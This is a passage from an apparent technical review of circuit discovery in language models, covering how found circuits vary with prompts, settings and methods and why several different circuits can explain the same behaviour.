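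This kind of test can distinguish two descriptions that would get the same faithfulness score. Suppose one multiple-choice question has options A, B, C and D, with D correct, and another has options E, Z, F and L, with F correct. The researcher copies some activations from the second question into the first. If those activations encode the position of the right answer, the model should answer C, the third option, and if they encode its letter, the model should answer F. Mueller and colleagues used DAS to find separate directions for these two variables in Llama-3.1. Swapping the position gave the predicted answer 77% of the time and swapping the letter 94%, averaged over layers and types of question pair.

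Even a perfect result would cover only the variables in the algorithm. The algorithm for multiple-choice questions looks up the position of the right answer, so a match doesn't explain how the model identifies the right option. In the shared task, versions of DAS with non-linear steps scored higher than ordinary DAS on several variables, but Arad and colleagues caution that these versions may themselves have learned the variables.

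## How much the graph changes with data and settings

A circuit can pass the tests described so far and still look quite different when someone repeats the search with new prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Every edge e has a population score, which is its average effect over all the prompts that belong to the task:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

S is the edge's effect on one prompt x with corrupted version x′. Nobody can run every possible prompt, so researchers average over a sample of n:

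estimate of μ(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

Selecting edges by these averages can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the graph. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the candidates A and B have population scores of 0.52 and 0.48. If each edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean, B will have the higher average and take A's place in about 13% of samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this happens in about 29% of samples. A circuit with many edges near the cut-off can change a lot this way.

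The overlap figures below are Jaccard overlaps, which are lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67.

### Resampled and rephrased prompts

The spreads in this example are realistic. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. These measurements had no estimation error, so the variation came from the prompts themselves. EAP added noise, and its standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Wu and colleagues removed some of that noise with a better estimator, CEAP.

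Méloux and colleagues then tested how much whole circuits change when the prompts change, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and, separately, paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean overlap between pairs of circuits.

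| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
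| Mean | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The low bootstrap figures are puzzling because, in theory, bootstrap samples and new datasets of the same size should vary by about the same amount. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse at matching the model. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than the sampling, so it is unclear which figures better represent ordinary practice.

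The circuits also varied with the settings used to find them. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement activation on Llama Instruct, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap on IOI was 0.07, where a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge. All seven IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so this result is little evidence of how much settings change circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

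A larger comparison used 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with many settings varied at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 70% of them. The circuits all fell within the same small part of the model, but most of the edges in that part varied from circuit to circuit.

Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more prompts or better estimates might remove some of it. Showing that different circuits do the same job requires deliberately searching for alternatives.

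### What counts as a high overlap

An overlap figure is hard to interpret unless we know how much random circuits of the same size would overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on new samples of prompts that require the model to copy a sequence of unrelated words. The resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.80 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. They contained about 31% of the smaller model's edges and 3% of the larger one's. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.01, so part of the difference comes from circuit size.

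Repeated runs provide a baseline for comparing circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether language models copy rare and common words with different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 0.37, but repeated runs at the same frequency overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares most of its overlap figures with a baseline from random circuits that have the same number of heads or neurons per layer as the real ones. On one task in Qwen3-VL-2B, the selected neurons overlapped by 0.28 across three random seeds, compared with a baseline of 0.06. On another task in Gemma-3-4B, the overlap was higher, at 0.72, but barely better than the baseline of 0.70.

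Some circuits are stable. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for the animacy circuit on three sets of prompts and found overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models, even though the circuits were small. In their paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) also describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable when the data is resampled. Their test used whole heads and MLPs as nodes, which leaves far fewer ways for two circuits to differ.

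How stable a circuit needs to be depends on its use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of autoencoder features to build vectors that change a model's behaviour. When the researchers resampled the examples for Gemma-2-2B, the edges overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. Each vector averages the directions of many features, so changing a few edges has little effect on it. An edge-by-edge written explanation of the same circuit would have changed much more.

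One can also compare edge scores without choosing a circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) ranked all the edges of Gemma-2-2B by importance for 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number, and measured the correlation between the rankings. The rankings differed depending on whether the first or the second number was longer, and exchanging the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. This method needs no cut-off for edges, but sorting the problems into groups requires a cut-off for the correlation. The problems all formed one group at 0.4 and about five groups at 0.6. A rank correlation also gives the order of thousands of negligible edges as much weight as the order of the important ones.

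### Crossing seven analytic choices

Mahale examined what happens when competent analysts make different but defensible choices. His study (August 2026) used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven things:

- the objective used to score edges
- the ablation method
- the way of corrupting prompts
- the metric for evaluating circuits
- the threshold that determines circuit size
- the wording of the prompts
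- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold. Each of the remaining 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program used the layers containing most of the circuit and the circuit's size class to write a short statement about the model, such as "early layers, distributed".

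The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Much of the low overlap comes from differences in size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Going by Mahale's counts, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other in about 47% of pairs, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller.

The statements are therefore more informative. Mahale's flip rate is the chance that two specifications give different statements. If n_c of the N specifications give statement c, then

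F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

| What Mahale compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Layers and size class | 73.2% |
| Layers and size class, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. In 41% of specifications, the circuit was large and mostly in early layers, and in 28% it was small and mostly in late layers. Standardising the evaluation metric lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice. Fixing the seed lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points, but sampling may still contribute to the disagreement, because removing one source seldom makes two statements match while six other choices still vary.

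The figure of 27.1% is the hardest to dismiss because circuit size can't affect it, but it averages over very different cases. All circuits of 5,000 edges or more gave the same statement. When the statement included the size class, the flip rate at each smaller size was between 34% and 58%. The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones at sizes up to 200 edges but less stable from 500 to 2,000. Large random circuits nearly always give the same statement because they include almost every component.

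Mahale also checked whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a prompt 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found that their differing circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts. They changed only the words, whereas Mahale also changed the method. Many of Mahale's circuits were also poor. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges. A careful analyst would probably reject the worst circuits, which might lower the flip rate.

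The threshold rule also affected the mix of circuits. It rejected 63% to 78% of specifications under three of the evaluation metrics but only 0.3% under comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, 52% of the surviving specifications used comprehensiveness, instead of the intended 25%.

### Circuits as evidence for regulators

Mahale wrote the statements to resemble entries in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The Act requires providers to describe "the general logic of the AI system" and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, but he worries that a provider might submit a circuit as evidence and that a second analyst with the same model and software might submit an incompatible one.

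He proposes that a claim should be admissible only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the specifications:

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.2, the loosest tolerance he considered, the share had to reach 80%, but it was 41%. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had two possible versions, reached only 73%.

The rule measures only agreement, so a vague or wrong statement could pass if every specification produced it. Mahale's results also cover only one task on one small model from 2019. When he published them, he had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M, so nobody knows whether the flip rates would be similar in the models that regulators care about.

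### Reporting stability and keeping edges that recur

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples and how much the circuit's error varies. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the corruption. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap test, only the circuit for agreement in GPT-2 small would qualify. A fixed minimum favours large circuits, so it would be more useful alongside a random baseline.

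Another option is to repeat the search and keep only the edges that recur. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in most runs, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies this idea to attribution graphs. It prunes one graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds, then records the share of settings in which each edge survives. Edges that survive every setting form the core, and those that survive fewer than half count as noise. If each setting were simply stricter than the last, the core would be identical to the strictest graph, so the method combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse.

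In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, graphs from different settings had an average overlap of about 0.34, and the core was about 40 times smaller than all the graphs combined. To test the core, Parekh replaced its nodes' activations with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as replacing every node kept under any setting. Replacing random nodes moved it 20% as far. The extra pruning added 5.5% to the running time. However, the graphs being compared all come from the same prompt and transcoder, so the core can still contain any errors these introduced.

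Keeping only edges with consistent scores doesn't necessarily make a circuit more like the full model. Nikankin and colleagues tested a filter that removes edges whose scores change sign between bootstrap samples, using six combinations of model and task from MIB. The filter improved CPR, which rewards high performance, in all six, but worsened CMD, which measures distance from the full model, in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28.

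### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee that limited changes to the prompts won't reverse the decision about an edge. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and find a circuit from the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is in the circuit.
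3. Include an edge if a statistical test shows that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.9. Exclude it if its chance of being left out exceeds τ.
4. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

The guarantee rests on a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them anyway, and the search sees exactly what it would have seen before. The replacement can therefore change an edge's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ keeps a majority as long as

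τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, it is 9. Nine replacements can lower the chance of selection by at most 0.37, from 0.90 to 0.53, while ten could lower it to just below 0.5. The same bound applies to added and deleted prompts.

Anani and colleagues prove that the edge would keep its majority on the changed dataset, but not their further claim that the decision itself would stay the same. If the edge's chance of selection fell from 0.90 to 0.53, a new run of the procedure would abstain.

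Tests of the method used GPT-2 small, EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. The next table gives the sizes of the smallest circuits that reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, as percentages of the model's edges.

| Task | EAP-IG | Certified | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI, longer prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-than | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

On longer IOI prompts with a distracting clause added, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, and an ordinary circuit of about the same size was right 85% of the time. These comparisons favour certification somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried several values of p and τ for each task and reported the best.

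A large radius requires deleting most of the data. The radii of 42 and 50 used a deletion probability of p = 0.99, so a typical run used only one of the 100 prompts, and about 37% of runs would be expected to have none. An edge has to matter on almost every prompt to stay in the certified circuit. The circuit is therefore closer to the set of edges that the prompts share than to an average over the task, and it would omit a connection that the model uses for only one of several templates.

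The computing time depends on the discovery method. If a method scores each prompt separately and then averages, researchers can store the scores and reuse them in every run. On an image classifier, 1,000 runs with stored scores took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run, while repeating the full search took 1,000 times as long. The same speedup should be possible with EAP-IG, though Anani and colleagues published timings only for the image model. ACDC can't reuse scores this way because each of its decisions depends on the edges it has already cut. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits with ACDC, so certifying even one would be impractical.

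The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts. The procedure could certify a different circuit with an equally large radius if the metric or ablation method were different.

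## When different graphs explain the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same faithfulness test. Suppose six edges each add 1 to a score, and the model answers correctly when the score reaches 3. Any three edges are enough, so there are 20 three-edge circuits. These form 10 pairs in which the two circuits share no edges, so two researchers could publish entirely different circuits that are both perfectly faithful.

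Testing the leftover edges would reveal the problem. Whichever three edges a researcher removes as the circuit, the other three still reach a score of 3, so the circuit can't be everything the model relies on. But more than one circuit can pass this test. If the answer needs a score of 4, any four edges are enough, the remaining two are not, and none of the four can be dropped, so all 15 four-edge circuits pass. Still, as long as effects add up and no edge lowers the score, two circuits with no edges in common can't both pass, because the leftovers of one would contain the other.

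### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer.

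They then tried to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates, which requires deciding which of a neuron's values count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. With a cutoff of 0.5 the neuron computes OR, and with 1.5 it computes AND, so both descriptions fit. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 descriptions that were consistent throughout, or about 45,500 in total.

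Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could use to compute XOR. They tested two of them by swapping activations and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their variables to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

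The circuit counts are higher than the number of separate mechanisms, because a working circuit with a harmless edge added counts as another circuit, and the researchers didn't test the leftover edges. The two matching formulas are stronger evidence that the explanation isn't unique, because they passed a test of the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

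Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to find a standalone circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty on the edges already used:

overlap penalty = (1/number of edges in the model) × Σ (chance that the new circuit keeps edge e), summed over the edges of the earlier circuit

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
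| Accuracy with all other edges at zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the leftover edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. On the other tasks (grammar and Python documentation), pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%. The components of the IOI circuits overlap more than their edges do, at 64%. But each circuit uses about 70% of all components, so they would overlap by about 54% by chance.

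Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches aren't converging on a common core. However, almost no edge would appear in all 20 circuits by chance, and those 11 edges alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. The circuits may share the edges that contribute most to the answer and differ mainly in the other 900 or so.

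### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges and found three that together achieve 86.7% accuracy without the others. They form a single path from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

This head is one of the hand-built IOI circuit's two negative name movers, heads that lower the scores of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's query or key inputs, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more. This would explain the circuit's high accuracy, but in the full model the head mostly attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. A standalone circuit can therefore solve a task by a method the full model doesn't use.

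Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, but the model clearly depends on the three edges jointly. The path alone can't explain this pattern, because cutting one edge blocks the path as completely as cutting two. Other routes through the same components must be involved. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to pick the wrong name.

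When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. They succeeded only after splitting the prompts by name order and finding a circuit for each half. But this makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can pick the first name without detecting that the other one repeats.

Circuit B can do the task with everything else in the model set to zero. In the leftover test, removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about chance. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the roughly 30,000 other remaining edges interfere with B.

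Zero ablation matters a lot here, because the intact model never runs with 96% of its edges set to zero. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads in each layer. When removed edges were set to zero, 4% of the edges found in at least one run appeared in every run. When they were replaced with corrupted activations, 29% did.

Circuits can also differ without zero ablation. Edge Pruning uses corrupted activations instead, and its IOI circuits overlapped by as little as 0.06 when Chen and colleagues trained them only to choose the right name. When they trained the circuits to match all of the model's next-token probabilities, the lowest overlap was 0.34, since fewer circuits can meet this more demanding target.

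### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect alternatives. Suppose each edge e adds a fixed vector s(e) to the model's scores, with one entry for each score on each prompt. The effect of a circuit C is then

effect of C = Σ s(e), summed over the edges in C

We can divide the range of each score into intervals of width δ, so each circuit falls into one combination of intervals. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must share a combination, and each of their scores differs by at most δ. If enough circuits share a combination, some of them must also have few edges in common, because only a limited number of circuits closely resemble any given one.

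For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges from 20. If each edge changes a single score by at most 1 and these changes add up, each circuit's total is between −10 and 10. Dividing that range into 200 intervals of width 0.1 puts at least 924 circuits in the same interval, so their totals differ by at most 0.1.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of scores grows. With three scores, the example has 8 million combinations of boxes, so no two circuits have to match. In the proof, each head and MLP has a single edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and about 10⁴⁷ possible circuits. With 100 boxes per score, the combinations outnumber the circuits once there are 24 scores, and a test on hundreds of prompts has many more scores than that.

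Two circuits with similar scores could also both be wrong. The proof assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model and that the effects of edges add up even when most of the model is missing. The proof therefore makes alternative circuits plausible in a large graph, but the evidence that they exist comes from the experiments.

### Circuits that differ but transfer

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. They used 75 word-copying circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five sets of words and three samples per set. Four of the sets each contained words of a different frequency, and the fifth mixed frequencies.

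If the model copied rare words by a separate mechanism, edges found only in rare-word circuits should help mainly with rare words. The researchers added the edges that appeared for only one set of words to a core of edges that appeared for all five sets. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the set the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own set.

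The size of the shared core depends on how strictly one defines it. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found for all five word sets recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found for at least three sets recovered at least 99% in every model with more than 70M parameters. An edge can be missing from one circuit because the search kept a substitute. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit, as with Chen and colleagues' 11 edges, can therefore underestimate how much the circuits share.

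Source-level evaluation would have hidden this difference. It raised the accuracy of the stricter core by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, because it also restored connections that ACDC had cut.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped residual stream vectors between prompts with words of different frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted vector at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used words of similar frequency. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one word frequency helped 94% to 99% as much at other frequencies as at their own.

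These results are informative only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired only copying, while ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired only the memorised answers.

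The usual procedure correctly separated the rules in all six models:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Result on each other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.79 | Almost unchanged accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 58% accuracy; rule-specific edges gave no benefit |

The mechanisms in the control were unusually distinct, so the tests might still miss mechanisms in a pretrained model that are only partly separate. Each circuit also kept or cut an edge at all token positions at once, which could hide differences between positions.

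### Why Mahale's circuits disagreed

Mahale argues that his IOI circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because their kappa was close to zero. But he also varied the method, and many of his circuits were poor. Two of his smallest circuits, with ten edges each, agreed on only about 52% of prompts, so many circuits of that size probably weren't doing the task. In contrast, every circuit in Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

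Kappa also measures whether circuits make the same mistakes, not whether they work. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

If two circuits make unrelated mistakes, they agree as often as expected by chance, so kappa is zero. This may be roughly true of the circuits studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues. In the four larger models, the circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%, and pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Unrelated mistakes at those accuracies would produce agreement on about 79% to 92% of prompts.

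Circuits can therefore transfer well and still have a kappa near zero. Mahale's result means that the errors of one of his circuits don't predict which prompts another will get wrong. It doesn't establish that the circuits use different mechanisms. Establishing that would require testing whether the accurate ones share a core or can replace one another.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons by changing the whole group and showing that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

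The first group came from Qwen3-0.6B, on questions that offered two cities as a country's capital. It passed the usual checks:

- Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect.
- The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect.
- The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones.

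But replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The values were nearly constant, typically differing by 0.12 from averages of around 2.5. The model needs this constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular country or capital. A graph that labelled these neurons "Paris" would be wrong despite passing all three checks.

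In the second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba (the intermediate answer), and then to the villain, Scar (the final answer). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Changing randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

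The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preference in Qwen3-1.7B, while Gemma-3-1B needed seven and Llama-3.2-1B needed eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the two answers' logits differed by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 cases where the difference was larger. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff was chosen after looking at some of the data.

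Separate groups of neurons could each produce the same behaviour because their effects add up. If each of 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1 and the behaviour requires a shift of 5, two groups of five with no neurons in common can each produce it. If the behaviour requires a shift of 7, any two groups that produce it must share at least two neurons. The effects in this experiment were roughly additive, so the separate groups may be parts of one distributed signal instead of separate mechanisms.

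Replacing the neurons' values with those from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. Part of the effect is therefore general disruption, and the neurons labelled "Simba" don't necessarily represent it.

### Four ways to read the evidence

When different graphs pass the same tests, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same set of circuits.

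| Explanation | What it predicts | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, sampled noisily | Circuits converge with more prompts and better scores | This is an estimate of the circuit, and these edges recur in a stated share of runs |
| A class of equivalent circuits | Circuits stay different but work on each other's prompts | This circuit is enough for the task, but others may do as well |
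| Parallel mechanisms | The behaviour survives without either mechanism but not without both | The model has two routes to the answer |
| Criteria too weak to choose | Stricter tests reject some of the circuits | This circuit passes the stated tests under the stated ablation |

Noise accounts for some of the variation. Wu and colleagues improved the edge scores, which made the circuits more alike without making them less faithful. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that, in vision transformers, circuits from repeated searches became steadily more consistent as the dataset grew. Anani and colleagues ran their certification procedure 40 times on each of 100 image classes, and the average overlap between runs was 0.97. But a search can be repeatable even when there are alternatives to the circuit it finds. In the six-edge example, a search that always kept the first three edges would return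 the same circuit each time, but 19 others would work as well.

The best evidence for equivalent circuits comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits transferred even when they shared few edges. A researcher can describe what equivalent circuits have in common, but can't conclude that an edge is unimportant just because one of them lacks it.

Evidence for parallel mechanisms is weaker. Chen and colleagues write that their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But removing circuit A was enough to destroy the behaviour, which wouldn't happen if B worked independently in the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider parallel routes possible in their own models, but say that confirming them would require ablating several circuits together. Rai and colleagues found separate mechanisms, but these handle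 different prompts, so they aren't parallel routes to the same answer.

At least some of the alternative circuits exist because the criteria are weak. Edge Pruning's circuits became more alike when they had to match all the model's predictions, and Yavuz's first group failed when the replacement values came from other questions. Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLPs also mattered more than random sets of the same size, even though the circuits were nearly the same for every task.

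Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to include a reason for leaving out each component it omits. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one lets people predict or control the behaviour well enough for their purpose. One working circuit may be enough for someone who wants to change an answer, but claiming that the model doesn't use a piece of information requires ruling out the alternatives.
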